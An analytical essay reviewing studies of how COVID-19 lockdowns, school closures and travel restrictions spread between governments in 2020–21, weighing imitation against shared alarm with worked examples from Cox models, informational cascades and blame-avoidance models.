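If governments were mainly copying each other in spring 2020, their own politics should have made little difference to what they did. Plümper and Neumayer (2022), in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, report that politics made little difference in 26 European democracies during the first wave (25 March to 9 May 2020), but not during the later waves (27 October 2020 to 19 May 2021). For each period, they predict a country's daily stringency index from the previous day's score, its death rate, its political characteristics and other national data.

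The table shows how many points each political characteristic added to the index per day, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Characteristic | First wave | Later waves |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister's party further right, by one standard deviation | 0.135 (−0.08 to 0.35) | 0.105 (0.03 to 0.18) |
| Government split among more parties, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.409 (−1.28 to 0.46) | −0.707 (−1.14 to −0.28) |
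| Opposition split among more parties, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −1.432 (−2.80 to −0.06) | 0.511 (0.13 to 0.89) |
| Civil liberties, one point out of 60 | −0.026 (−0.13 to 0.08) | 0.041 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| Trust in other people, one standard deviation | −0.141 (−0.47 to 0.19) | −0.156 (−0.29 to −0.02) |

These small effects accumulate because, in the later waves, 96.4% of each day's score carried over to the next. A daily addition of 0.105 eventually comes to 0.105 / (1 − 0.964), or about 2.9 points. By the same calculation, one standard deviation more trust lowers the index by about 4.3 points. Plümper and Neumayer think that governments in high-trust countries could rely more on voluntary compliance. They also think that countries with strong civil liberties had stricter rules because voters there had more reason to believe the restrictions would be temporary.

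Plümper and Neumayer give two reasons why party politics was largely absent at first. Nobody knew which measures would work, so parties had little basis for disagreement, and voters rallied behind whoever was in office. The German Greens supported the governing coalition's restrictions, and in the Netherlands a politician from an opposition party temporarily became health minister. By autumn, voters were tired of restrictions and opposition parties could gain by criticising them. In the US, however, Plümper and Neumayer note that party politics influenced states' measures from the start.

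The two waves do differ, but less sharply than Plümper and Neumayer suggest. The estimated daily effects of trust and of the prime minister's party are about the same size in both periods. They add up to less in the first wave, about 2.0 points for the party, but the main difference is that the first-wave estimates have a wider margin of error, because they cover only 46 days and the later ones cover 205. Only the effect of a divided opposition clearly changed, and Plümper and Neumayer suspect that the first-wave result was due to chance. Their first wave also begins on 25 March, after most European governments had acted, so the analysis can show why some stayed stricter than others but has little bearing on why they closed schools when they did.

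European restrictions were most alike on 1 April 2020, when the standard deviation of the index was 7.2 points. In the later waves it never fell below 9. Either imitation or shared alarm could produce this similarity. Plümper and Neumayer include no measure of neighbouring countries' policies. They attribute the remaining differences to chance circumstances, such as which expert had the most influence in a country.

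Another version of the analysis includes only days on which a country had more than one COVID-19 death per million people. This leaves 18 countries in the first wave, and among them higher deaths were associated with stricter measures. This is a further reason to doubt that European governments ignored their own epidemics.

### Tightening without loosening

Most studies of diffusion cannot show whether governments also copied the lifting of restrictions. Event-history models stop tracking a country once it adopts a measure, and in the simulation by Oswald and colleagues no country leaves lockdown. Givens and Mistur cover the first reopenings, but they fit a single coefficient to both increases and decreases in restrictions. That coefficient would be positive even if governments had copied only the increases.

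In *Decision-Making in the Dark*, Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025) used daily data for OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022 to relate each country's stringency index separately to its neighbours' tightening and loosening in the preceding days. Countries tended to tighten restrictions after their neighbours did, but neighbours' loosening had no discernible effect. This pattern was more pronounced in countries with weaker institutions. Curini and colleagues infer that governments may have lifted some restrictions too late.

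In 2020, Sebhatu and colleagues warned that governments might copy each other in lifting restrictions and do so at the wrong time for their own epidemics. The OECD data suggest that this was not a general problem.

In *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an essay for the free-market think tank ECAEF, Curini reports that a rise of one standard deviation in a country's own deaths per million went with a modest increase in its stringency index. A rise of one standard deviation in its neighbours' average stringency went with an increase about twice as large. So governments did respond to their own epidemics, though apparently less than to their neighbours' restrictions. The factor of two probably overstates the difference, because deaths are a late sign of an outbreak.

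Curini also argues that governments were emulating others rather than learning from them, because measures spread from the nearest countries and not from those with the best results. This pattern is good evidence that governments weren't simply adopting what had worked elsewhere, but they could still have learned from a neighbour's closure that the virus was close.

### Why loosening did not spread

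Curini offers three domestic explanations for the asymmetry. The ECAEF essay reports no tests of them, but other evidence can support or weaken the implications of each.

One possible reason is that restrictions created groups with an interest in keeping them. Some governments set up special pandemic committees that would lose their purpose when the emergency ended, virologists became public figures, and some businesses benefited from emergency spending. Such groups take time to form, so their influence should have been weakest during the first reopenings and grown later. But Plümper and Neumayer report that many European governments were already slow to lift restrictions in late spring and early summer 2020, and that restrictions were slightly less strict on average in the later waves, when these groups should have been well established. Vested interests may have prolonged particular measures,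 but they are unlikely to be the main reason governments were slow to lift restrictions.

Curini also believes that governments and the public overestimated the risk of reopening and underestimated the harm of staying closed. His main example is schools, where many people wrongly assumed that remote lessons were an adequate substitute. The spring of 2020 offers some support for his view, since infections fell faster than many virologists had expected. However, misjudgement is hard to tell from caution. A reopening that goes wrong can fill hospitals within weeks, while the harm from waiting builds up more slowly. A government with little spare hospital capacity might sensibly wait longer than its neighbours even if it judged the risk correctly.

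Caution explains Curini's own comparison of Switzerland and Italy better than misjudgement does. In the winter of 2020–21, Switzerland opened its ski resorts, confident that it could handle a rise in infections. Italy kept its resorts closed because its government feared it could not. If Italy's institutions really were less able to cope, this fear was reasonable. Plümper and Neumayer likewise find that in the later waves, countries with fewer intensive-care beds had stricter measures.

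The remaining explanation is that leaders who had defended tough restrictions feared that lifting them would look inconsistent or incompetent. If so, new leaders should have been more willing to follow a neighbour's reopening than those who had imposed the rules. There is little evidence on this from Europe in the first year of the pandemic. The 26 countries that Plümper and Neumayer studied held only five national elections in that time, and none put a different party in charge. Curini and colleagues cover a longer period with more changes of leader, including the change of president in the United States in January 2021.

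Reluctance to change course would also discourage governments from reimposing restrictions as well as lifting them. A leader who had promised in summer that the worst was over would have found it embarrassing to close restaurants again in October, yet governments across Europe tightened their rules that autumn. The explanation works only if leaders found it more embarrassing to admit that a restriction was no longer needed than to admit that a reopening had failed. That is possible, but Curini doesn't say why it would be true.

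The course of an epidemic may partly explain why governments followed their neighbours into restrictions but not out of them, even if they had none of these motives and cared only about infections at home. A country's own figures are out of date when infections are rising, so a neighbour's decision to close may be the best available warning. Once infections are falling, a government can see the decline in its own figures and has less to learn from a neighbour's reopening. It may even have a reason to wait, since the reopening could lead to more infections crossing the border.

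This would also fit the stronger pattern in countries with weaker institutions. Curini counts trustworthy data among the strengths of well-governed countries and argues that these countries relied more on their own epidemiological trends. A government without such data would have had more reason to treat a neighbour's closure as a warning.

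## Were governments copying each other or reacting to the same news?

Governments probably did both, but none of the studies of school and workplace closures can measure how much of the rush of March 2020 came from each. The number of countries that had already acted rose every day that month, along with the worldwide death toll, the alarm over Italy and the urgency of WHO's statements. A government that reacted only to the news would therefore have closed its schools in about the same week as one that only copied its neighbours.

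WHO's announcements seem to have prompted governments to act, even to adopt measures that WHO advised against. There is also some evidence that governments copied each other in ways that shared alarm cannot easily explain, but the best of it concerns border restrictions rather than lockdowns.

### Ten countries that ignore each other

Consider ten hypothetical countries whose governments pay no attention to one another. When WHO makes an announcement, all ten governments immediately decide to close their schools, but some need longer than others to arrange it. The table shows what happens each day.

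| Days after the announcement | Already closed | Still open | Close that day | Share of open countries that close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Governments can appear to copy each other even if each one reacts to the same news without knowing what the others are doing. If their delays in reacting cluster around a typical length, each remaining country will usually be more likely to close its schools on a given day the more countries have already done so. A researcher who had only the dates would wrongly conclude that there was strong imitation.

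Counting time from each country's first case, as Sebhatu and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose five of the ten countries had their first case 20 days before the announcement and close their schools 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5 days after it. The other five had their first case 10 days before the announcement and close their schools 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days after it. A Cox model compares countries that are the same number of days past their first case. Day 13 for the earlier group fell a week before the announcement, when no country had closed its schools. Day 13 for the later group falls three days after the announcement, when two countries have already closed theirs. One country in the later group closes its schools that day, and the model attributes that closure to the two earlier ones.

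The same thing happens at each of the five closures among the countries hit later. The other five countries close on days 21 to 25, when no others are left for comparison. They all face the same count on any given day, so their closures add no information. Every informative comparison therefore suggests imitation, and the estimated hazard ratio has no upper limit. The choice of clock makes the problem worse, because it means comparing days after the announcement with days before it.

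Counting earlier adopters within a region, as Sebhatu and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the count rises over time in every region.

If the clock started on the same date for all ten countries, the model would compare them only on the same day, when they all have the same count. The count would then cancel out, and the model would give no estimate. This is correct because the dates contain no evidence for or against copying. Such evidence requires countries that had seen different numbers of their peers act by the same date.

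### The pandemic declaration and five measures

Shen and Vega's *Diffusion by Leadership* estimates the effects of a common signal and of earlier adopters in the same model. They argue that WHO exercised leadership by actively promoting certain measures, which governments adopted because they trusted its expertise. WHO had little other influence, since it could neither punish governments nor pay them. But it was widely trusted, and 83% of the political and other elites in one international survey gave it a positive score.

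The test depends on WHO having favoured only some measures. In its joint report with China on 28 February, and again on 7 March, it suggested that countries with outbreaks prepare to close schools and workplaces and suspend large gatherings. Since 10 January it had advised against restricting international travel, and it discouraged limits on movement within countries. If governments were following WHO's guidance, its declaration of a pandemic on 11 March should have sped up the measures it recommended and slowed the ones it discouraged.

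Shen and Vega fitted a separate Cox model for each measure, with time measured from the tenth case in a country's region. The main variable is 1 on the five days from 11 March and 0 otherwise. The models also include the number of countries that had already adopted the measure, worldwide and in the region; worldwide cases and deaths; and the country's own cases, air traffic, population age and healthcare capacity. Separate variables mark the five days after the United States and China adopted the measure.

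| Measure | WHO's advice | Pandemic declaration | More adopters worldwide | More adopters in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closures | For | Faster | Faster | Faster |
| Workplace closures | For | Faster | Faster | No clear effect |
| Cancelled public events | For | Faster | Faster | No clear effect |
| Domestic travel restrictions | Against | No clear effect | Faster | Faster |
| International travel bans | Against | No clear effect | Faster | Faster |

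Where the regional count mattered, its effect was about twice as strong as the worldwide count's. The WHO declaration did not slow travel restrictions, although Shen and Vega had expected it to. They suggest that a government facing heavy losses would rather fail by acting than by doing nothing, and that closing borders was already a familiar response that reassured the public. They don't claim that WHO was the main cause of the wave.

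The worldwide count is poor evidence of imitation because it would also have predicted closures among the ten countries that ignored each other. The regional count is more informative, and it had no clear effect on workplace closures or public events. Sebhatu and colleagues found a regional effect for every measure among OECD countries, but their main model had no variable for the declaration.

Worldwide deaths and cases rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. More deaths went with faster adoption, and more cases with slower adoption. Shen and Vega infer that the early rise in cases around China did not worry governments, which became alarmed only when people began dying elsewhere. That may be true, but when two variables are this closely correlated, the correlation alone can often give them opposite signs in the same model.

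Little of this changed after WHO formally declared an emergency on 30 January. Shen and Vega conclude that a clear political message moved governments where a legal instrument had not. But WHO had the same expertise and reputation on both dates, while the outbreak had shut down Italy by March. In January, WHO had also not yet named school or workplace closures, so governments had less specific advice to follow. The weak response to the January declaration suggests that WHO's authority was not enough on its own, and that governments took its statements more seriously once the danger was visible.

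### How much the five-day window can show

All the countries in a region have the same starting date in these models, so on any day counted from that date they are either all inside the five-day window or all outside it. The models can therefore estimate the effect of the declaration only by comparing regions. If one region reached ten cases on 20 February and another on 5 March, day 20 is 11 March in the first and 25 March in the second. If countries in the first region close their schools faster on day 20 than those in the second, the estimated effect of the declaration includes that difference, along with the effects of anything else about those regions and dates that the other variables miss. For this estimate, the number of regions matters more than the number of countries, which is over a hundred.

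Shen and Vega report that the result holds when every country has the same starting date. A Cox model cannot estimate the effect in that case, because the indicator for the 11 to 15 March window would have the same value for every country on any given day and would cancel out. Estimating it requires a model with an assumed shape for the baseline rate, and they report that their findings also hold in three such models. But in such a model, any burst of closures above the assumed curve between 11 and 15 March counts as an effect of the declaration, whatever caused it.

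Much else happened around those days. The table combines a timeline from *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) with American dates from *Policy diffusion in federal systems during a state of emergency* (Elhadad and Sommer, 2022), and adds two other well-known events.

| Date in March 2020 | Event | In the five-day window? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Reported cases pass 100,000 worldwide | No |
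| 11 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, and President Trump announces a ban on travel from Europe | Yes |
| 13 | Europe becomes the centre of the outbreak, and the United States declares a national emergency | Yes |
| 16 | Imperial College London publishes its simulation, and President Trump announces a 15-day plan to slow the spread | No |
| 17 | The European Union votes to ban entry by travellers from outside it | No |

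The window cannot separate the effect of WHO's announcement from the effects of the American travel ban that same evening or the news of 13 March. Shen and Vega account for the United States using only the days after it adopted the measure in question, not the days after it raised the alarm.

The Imperial College report appeared on 16 March, a day after the window closed, so it can't explain the closures within the window, but it may explain some later ones. If governments in several countries read the same projection on the same day, they could all tighten restrictions that week without copying each other. The worldwide count of adopters was already high by then, so these closures could easily look like imitation in the models. A burst of closures after the report would also raise the count outside the window, making the declaration's effect look smaller than it was.

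Governments could also have copied each other within the five-day window. If the declaration prompted ten governments to act on Thursday and twenty more copied them by Sunday, all thirty closures would fall within it. Shen and Vega added terms that let the declaration and the number of earlier adopters affect each other, and found that both still mattered. This makes it less likely that the apparent effect of one is really due to the other, but it is still unclear which closures in those five days were copies.

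The dates add to the uncertainty because the Oxford tracker uses the day a measure took effect. A government that decided on Friday 13 March to close workplaces from Monday would fall outside the window even if it was responding directly to WHO, and one that had decided before the declaration could fall inside it.

### When governments took the alarm but not the advice

Worsnop and colleagues recorded when each country first restricted international travel against WHO's advice, for instance by refusing entry, suspending flights or imposing quarantine. The number of countries doing so for the first time was highest in the days after WHO's announcements of 30 January and 11 March. By the end of March, every country under the agreement had imposed such a restriction, compared with at most a quarter in earlier outbreaks.

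They allowed for worldwide case numbers, press coverage and about twenty other events, including the first case in each part of the world. They also compared the days just before and just after each announcement, reasoning that its exact date was partly chance. Where possible, they used the day a government announced a restriction, which avoids much of the dating problem. They left out the countries of the Schengen area, which have a common border policy and acted together. Counting those countries separately would have made their coordination look like a wave of independent decisions or of copying.

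The windows are still hard to tell apart because some of them overlap. Worsnop and colleagues used the three days after each event as its window. The window for 30 January shares two days with the window for 29 January, when the United Arab Emirates reported the first cases in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. The window for 11 March shares one day with the window for 13 March, when Europe became the centre of the outbreak. The analysis covers fewer than 90 days, so a few busy days can greatly affect the results.

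These results conflict with those of Shen and Vega, who found little response to the January emergency and no clear effect of the March declaration on travel bans. The conflict may be partly due to definitions, since a country that began quarantining travellers in early February and banned them in March enters the first analysis in February, before its ban. The two teams also measured time differently. Bickley, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?*, found the same two clusters in data on 185 countries. Screening, quarantine and partial bans spread in late January and early February and again in mid-March, while nearly all complete border closures came after the pandemic declaration.

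If the announcements sped up border restrictions as well as school closures, governments seem to have taken them as a warning of serious danger and then chosen their own responses, so "leadership" does not quite describe WHO's role. Several governments, including those of Argentina, Jamaica, Japan, Paraguay and the United States, publicly cited one of the two announcements as the reason for restricting travel. Such statements are better evidence of WHO's influence than matching dates, though a government that already wanted to close its border would also have found WHO's alarm a convenient justification.

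This analysis doesn't rule out copying, because it counts new restrictions per day and has no variable for earlier adopters. A government that followed its neighbour two days after a WHO announcement looks the same in the data as one that responded to the announcement itself.

### Hospitals, older populations and open economies

Domestic conditions could explain why some governments reacted to the same news sooner than others, even if they weren't copying each other. In *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, Siedschlag and Yan (2020) studied how soon governments in 124 countries acted after their first confirmed case. Countries with weaker health systems and older populations introduced their first domestic restriction sooner. Neither characteristic affected how quickly a country reached its strictest level of response, but smaller economies and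 those more open to trade reached it faster.

Governments with more confirmed cases also tended to start restrictions sooner and move to the strictest level faster. However, the analysis leaves out every government that acted before its first case, because the method cannot handle a negative waiting time. Those governments are the least likely to have been responding to cases at home.

Siedschlag and Yan found that governments were more likely to introduce their first restriction after WHO's pandemic announcement. But their model does not include what other countries had done, so the effect of the announcement may include imitation. The finding is also based on a minority of the data, since only about 15% of the days on which countries had yet to act came after the announcement. Most countries with a recorded case had already introduced a restriction by then, and closing one level of schools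 or limiting gatherings was enough to count.

The evidence on health systems is inconsistent. The OECD result for hospital beds agrees with Siedschlag and Yan, but in Shen and Vega's models, healthcare capacity made no clear difference to any of the five measures. They measured capacity with an index of how well a country could prevent, detect and treat disease, and measured time from the region's tenth case instead of the country's first. A government with weak hospitals may also have been poor at finding its first case. If so, its epidemic began earlier than it appeared to, and its apparent speed after the first case partly reflects late detection.

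A country with many international visitors was more likely to import the virus, but it also lost more by closing its borders. Bickley and colleagues found that more globalised countries were generally more likely to restrict travel, after accounting for the timing of their outbreaks. Those that also had effective governments were more cautious about restricting travel and tended to have more confirmed cases by the time they first did so. The researchers did not find the same caution with domestic measures, which suggests that trade and travel commitments contributed to it.

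Hospitals, age structures and trade links hardly changed between February and March, so they cannot explain why so many governments acted in the same two weeks. They can explain the order in which governments acted once something else had prompted them. If that prompt was a worldwide alarm, governments could have acted at nearly the same time without copying each other, with domestic conditions determining how long each took to respond, as in the example of the ten countries.

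That account could even explain regional clusters, because neighbouring countries often have similar populations and health systems and would react after similar delays. It fits less well with the finding by Mistur and colleagues that restrictions followed those of neighbours over the course of 2020, since their method removes the effect of fixed national characteristics. It fits better with the finding by Curini and colleagues that loosening did not spread, since there was no worldwide announcement calling on governments to reopen.

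### American states and their neighbours

The governors of the American states received the same national news on the same days. If they reacted only to that news, their decisions should have differed only because of conditions in their own states, not because of what neighbouring states did. A statewide lockdown meant an order to stay at home, which was stricter than most of the measures in the international studies. California issued the first on 19 March, three days after the federal government announced its 15-day plan. Forty-two states issued one, the last being Missouri and South Carolina on 6 April. Five states issued no such order during the first wave, and in another three only some local authorities did.

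Elhadad and Sommer found no link between how quickly a US state locked down and how quickly its neighbours did. States acted sooner if they had more popular governors, Democratic governments, higher public spending or a larger share of federal COVID-19 funding, and if more of their residents searched for information about the virus. The share of the population that had died of COVID-19 made little difference. This is evidence against copying between neighbours, and shared news is less of a problem here than in comparisons between countries.

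It is far from decisive, though. With only 50 states, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect of neighbours. The earlier research that Elhadad and Sommer review found that neighbouring states did influence social distancing measures, while a state's own case numbers had only a minor effect on their timing. That research also found that states with more Trump supporters were slower to impose distancing measures, whereas Elhadad and Sommer found that states where President Trump had higher approval ratings locked down faster. Since even the direction of this relationship differs between analyses, the absence of a neighbour effect in one of them shouldn't carry much weight.

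Governors may also have copied states that did not border their own. California's order was national news within hours, and a governor in Ohio could follow it as easily as one in Nevada. If many did, a test limited to neighbouring states would not detect the copying. Within one country, the first state's decision is news that reaches every governor at once, so a common shock can also be the start of copying.

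### What would separate copying from shared alarm

Researchers can remove the effect of worldwide news by comparing countries only on the same calendar day. They can do this with a fixed effect for each day or, in a Cox model, by measuring time from the same date for every country. Whatever remains must come from differences between countries on that day, such as how many of their neighbours had already acted. Givens and Mistur had the data to make this comparison but did not. Sebhatu and colleagues tested a term for the period after 11 March, which accounts for a single jump in alarm but not for its rise from day to day.

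Bickley and colleagues came closest to separating copying from reacting to the same news. In part of their analysis, they grouped countries by the date of the first confirmed case and compared them only within each group, so that the countries were at the same stage of their recorded epidemics. For each country, they averaged the travel restrictions of other countries, weighted by the share of its visitors who came from each. If 60% of a country's visitors come from a country that bans some arrivals, which scores 3 on the tracker's scale, and 40% from one with no restrictions, which scores 0, the average is 1.8. Countries were more likely to restrict travel when this average was higher, and tourism predicted the spread of restrictions better than other kinds of closeness did. The analysis also accounted for confirmed cases in the countries the visitors came from.

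Worldwide alarm cannot easily explain that result, so it is some of the best evidence that governments responded to each other's decisions. But it concerns travel restrictions, and some reasons for matching another country's restrictions do not apply to school closures. A government may retaliate against a country that bars its citizens, or expect travellers turned away elsewhere to arrive at its own airports. The members of the European Union also agreed on their entry ban together. A similar analysis of school closures, with neighbours in place of tourism partners, would be more relevant to lockdowns.

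Same-day comparisons don't rule out regional alarm as the reason neighbouring governments acted alike. An outbreak in northern Italy frightened people in Austria more than people in Argentina, and would have done so even if Italy had kept its schools open. Controlling for neighbours' confirmed cases, as Givens and Mistur did, only partly solves this problem, because case counts don't measure how frightening the news was.

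A stronger design would use decisions that neighbours made early or late for reasons unrelated to the virus. Some countries, for example, had school holidays in early March and could put off a decision about closing schools. Others had to wait for a parliament to meet or for an election to pass. Countries next to one that delayed for such reasons should also have acted later than similar countries elsewhere if governments copied their neighbours, but not if they were only reacting to the news.

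Matching details that no common source recommended would also help distinguish copying from a shared reaction to the news. WHO and the Imperial College researchers could have led many governments to close schools in the same week, but neither told them to limit gatherings to the same unusual number of people or to use the same wording in a decree. If such details spread from one government to the next, they would be hard to explain without copying. None of these studies used accidental delays or matching details, so the evidence on whether the closures themselves came from imitation or shared alarm is still mainly their dates.

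## Why would a government copy a measure before anyone knows whether it works?

Another country's closure can be evidence that the danger is real, and copying it can protect a leader from blame. Both are reasons to act before anyone knows whether closures work, so imitation need not be thoughtless. But a government that treats a neighbour's closure as evidence should stop following once it has better information of its own, while a leader trying to avoid blame may follow even when the neighbour seems to be wrong.

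Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, build this distinction into a general model of policy change. In their model, a government values a policy by multiplying its expected effectiveness by its payoff, meaning the votes it brings and how well it suits the government's aims. Other countries' choices can change either number. A government could therefore decide to close its schools because a neighbour did, without changing its opinion of whether closures work.

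### Six mechanisms and the traces they leave

Researchers have named several ways one government's choice can affect another's. The table draws on *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), an overview of how free markets and democracy spread; *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008); and *Diffusion by Leadership*.

| Mechanism | Why a government adopts the measure | What the data should show |
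|---|---|---|
| Learning | It worked elsewhere | Countries follow successes and ignore failures |
| Imitation | Others have adopted it | Countries follow their peers before any results are known |
| Competition | It would otherwise lose business or investment | Countries follow their economic rivals, near or far |
| Coercion | A powerful state or lender demands it | The countries most dependent on that power act soonest |
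| Normative pressure | Respectable states are expected to have it | Adoption follows years of campaigning |
| Leadership | A trusted body recommends it | Adoption speeds up after the recommendation |

Shen and Vega argue that only imitation and leadership are fast enough to explain a wave that lasted weeks. Women's suffrage, for example, took more than 80 years of campaigning before it spread easily. But the time other policies took doesn't show how fast each mechanism can work.

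The speed at which lockdowns spread is a good argument that governments were not learning from their neighbours, but it is a weaker argument against the other mechanisms. Coercion can work quickly, since a lender can make demands overnight. The better reason to dismiss it is that nobody seems to have applied any. Simmons and colleagues say that anyone who claims coercion must identify who exerted the pressure and through what channel. New norms take years to build, but governments already accepted a duty to protect lives, and their critics could appeal to it at once.

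Competition could also lead governments to copy each other within days. A government that fears losing orders to factories abroad has less reason to keep its own factories open once its rivals have closed theirs. This might explain workplace closures but hardly school closures. Givens and Mistur found no sign that trading partners influenced each other's restrictions, but countries that trade with each other are not necessarily rivals. Simmons and colleagues recommend looking at countries that sell similar goods to the same markets.

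Shipan and Volden's study of smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 shows how much an estimate of imitation can depend on accounting for other mechanisms. They counted a city as imitating if it followed its nearest larger neighbour. When they considered imitation alone, a restriction in the larger city roughly tripled the odds that the smaller one would adopt it. Once they accounted for learning, competition and coercion by state governments, the increase was only about 58%. The effect of imitation also appears to fade quickly. When they used the larger city's policy from two years earlier, the increase was just over a quarter, while the effects of learning and competition kept more than three-quarters of their strength.

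Shipan and Volden measured learning by the share of a state's population living in cities that already had a given smoking restriction, because more adopters give a city more opportunity to learn. Sebhatu and colleagues treated a similar regional count as a sign of mimicry. Shipan and Volden could defend their reading because cities seldom repealed smoking restrictions and researchers had confirmed the benefits. Lockdowns had no such record in March 2020, so imitation is the better reading there. That reading depends on how little time governments had to learn, though, because the count alone can't distinguish learning from imitation.

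### How sensible decisions can add up to a mistake

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that many people deciding one after another can settle on the wrong choice even if each one reasons correctly. In an informational cascade, people ignore their own information because the choices they have seen others make outweigh it.

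Applied to school closures, their simplest model assumes that closing is either right for every country or wrong for every country, with even odds at the start. Governments decide one after another. Each government has a report from its own scientists that is right 60% of the time, and it can see what earlier governments did but not their reports. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

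Suppose closing is right, and Northland decides first, then Midland, then Southland. Northland has only its own report and follows it. Midland can work out what that report recommended from Northland's decision. If Midland's own report agrees, it does the same as Northland. If not, the two reports cancel out and Midland tosses a coin.

| Northland's report | Midland's report | Chance | What they do |
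|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | 36% | Both close |
| Close | Stay open | 24% | Half the time both close, otherwise they differ |
| Stay open | Close | 24% | Half the time both stay open, otherwise they differ |
| Stay open | Stay open | 16% | Both stay open |

Altogether, both countries close 48% of the time, both stay open 28% of the time, and they differ 24% of the time.

Now suppose that both have closed but Southland's report recommends staying open. If closing is right, the chance of this combination is 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192. If closing is wrong, it is 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168. The probability that closing is right is 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.168), or 53%, so Southland closes against the advice of its own scientists. It would also have closed if they had agreed, so other governments can't infer from its decision what the report recommended. The next government is in the same position as Southland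 and closes too, as does each one after it, so a hundred closures provide no more evidence than the first two.

If Northland and Midland choose differently, their decisions cancel out and Southland decides as if it were first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten governments have decided is below 0.1%. The probability that the chain eventually settles on the wrong choice is 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 37%.

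A government that ignored all the others would be wrong 40% of the time, and copying improves on that very little. If 21 governments shared their reports and followed the majority of them, they would be wrong only about 17% of the time. Most of this information goes unused because governments see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them.

The order of decisions also matters, and in this example later governments do better if the first to decide is slightly less well informed than they are. If Northland's report is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, Midland always defers to Northland, as does every government after it, and they are wrong 39% of the time. If Northland's report is right only 59% of the time, Midland trusts its own report whenever the two conflict. Later governments then have more information and are wrong about 34% of the time. China and Italy, the early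 movers of 2020, had seen far more of the disease than anyone else. Deferring to a government that knows much more is safer than deferring to one that knows slightly more, at least on how dangerous the virus was.

Cascades are also fragile. Governments whose own reports point the other way are only 53% confident, so a single public report can change their minds, even if it is slightly less reliable than their own. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where 60% of growers had switched to a hybrid corn by 1947. Two years later only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. Lockdowns did not collapse like this, and Curini and colleagues found no sign that loosening spread between neighbours. Later news may have confirmed the danger, or governments may have had reasons other than information to keep conforming.

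The 37% is an illustration, not an estimate for 2020, because the model differs from the real situation in several ways. The right date for closing schools in Italy may have been too early for a country without an outbreak. Scientists in different countries read many of the same studies, so pooling their reports would have reduced the error by less than the model implies. Governments also published case counts and explained their decisions. They could reveal some doubt by choosing partial measures, such as closing only universities. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that choices generally converge on the right answer when people can choose any point on a continuous scale.

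Bikhchandani and colleagues show that an unreliable public announcement made before anyone has acted can leave some people worse off, because early decisions then reveal less about private information. They doubt that health authorities should always hurry to publish unreliable findings. But once a cascade has begun, any public information is welcome in their model, because further decisions no longer reveal any private information.

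### Copying to avoid blame

In the cascade model, everyone wants to make the right decision. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, studied company managers who also care how others judge their ability. Under some circumstances, these managers ignore substantial information of their own and copy each other's investments, which is wasteful for society but can be rational for a manager worried about reputation.

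The same reasoning could apply to a political leader. Suppose every neighbouring country has closed its schools, and a prime minister thinks there is a 60% chance that this is a mistake. The prime minister would lose 4 points of popularity by being wrong along with everyone else, and 10 by being wrong alone. The expected loss is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points from closing and 0.4 × 10 = 4 points from staying open, so the prime minister closes the schools. With these penalties, staying open would be safer for the prime minister's career only if the chance that closing was a mistake were above 71%.

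Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able people's information to be more closely correlated than other people's. If good forecasters tend to see the same thing, agreeing with someone makes a person look able. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the model produces herding without this correlation in all but degenerate cases. If this result carries over to politics, leaders could have reason to copy each other even if voters don't expect all competent governments to see the same evidence.

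Leaders can also use expert opinion to protect themselves from blame. Braun and Gilardi describe "symbolic imitation", in which politicians adopt an approved policy to show that they are acting properly. This can help them lose fewer votes over an unpopular measure. In March 2020, a leader could have cited WHO's recommendations for this purpose as easily as a neighbouring country's example.

Blame avoidance can explain the copying only if voters punish a leader more for a lone mistake than for a shared one, or if leaders believe voters will. The example also leaves out that a leader who defies the others and turns out to be right may gain a great deal.

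### When nobody can estimate the odds

The prime minister in the example could at least estimate the chance of being wrong. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such measurable risks from situations in which nobody can assign probabilities, now called Knightian uncertainty. In *Covid-19 Policy Convergence in Response to Knightian Uncertainty* (2022), Sayers, Scholtz and colleagues argue that politicians faced this kind of uncertainty early in the pandemic, and that it led them to agree with one another so that they would share the blame if things went wrong. In Canada, the government and opposition broadly agreed on restrictions and on more than C$300 billion in subsidies.

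In their model, politicians choose between two policies at the same time. Because experts can't rank the policies, both carry the same reward R and punishment P, which politicians who make the same choice divide equally. The payoff to each of them is

payoff = s × (R − P) / n

where s is the share of the public that favours the policy and n is the number of politicians who choose it. Suppose that two of three politicians support a lockdown. Joining them gives the remaining one s × (R − P) / 3, while opposing it alone gives (1 − s) × (R − P). If rewards exceed punishments, joining is better only when more than 75% of the public favours the lockdown.

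This result does not support the idea that politicians agree in order to share blame. When R is larger than P, joining the others mainly means sharing the credit, which makes agreement less attractive. Without sharing, a bare majority of the public would be enough to produce agreement. Sharing encourages agreement only if politicians expect more blame than credit. With R = 1, P = 3 and an evenly divided public, the expected payoff is −0.33 for joining the other two and −1 for standing alone. Leaders may well have expected mostly blame in March 2020, although voters, at least in Europe, then rallied behind whoever was in office.

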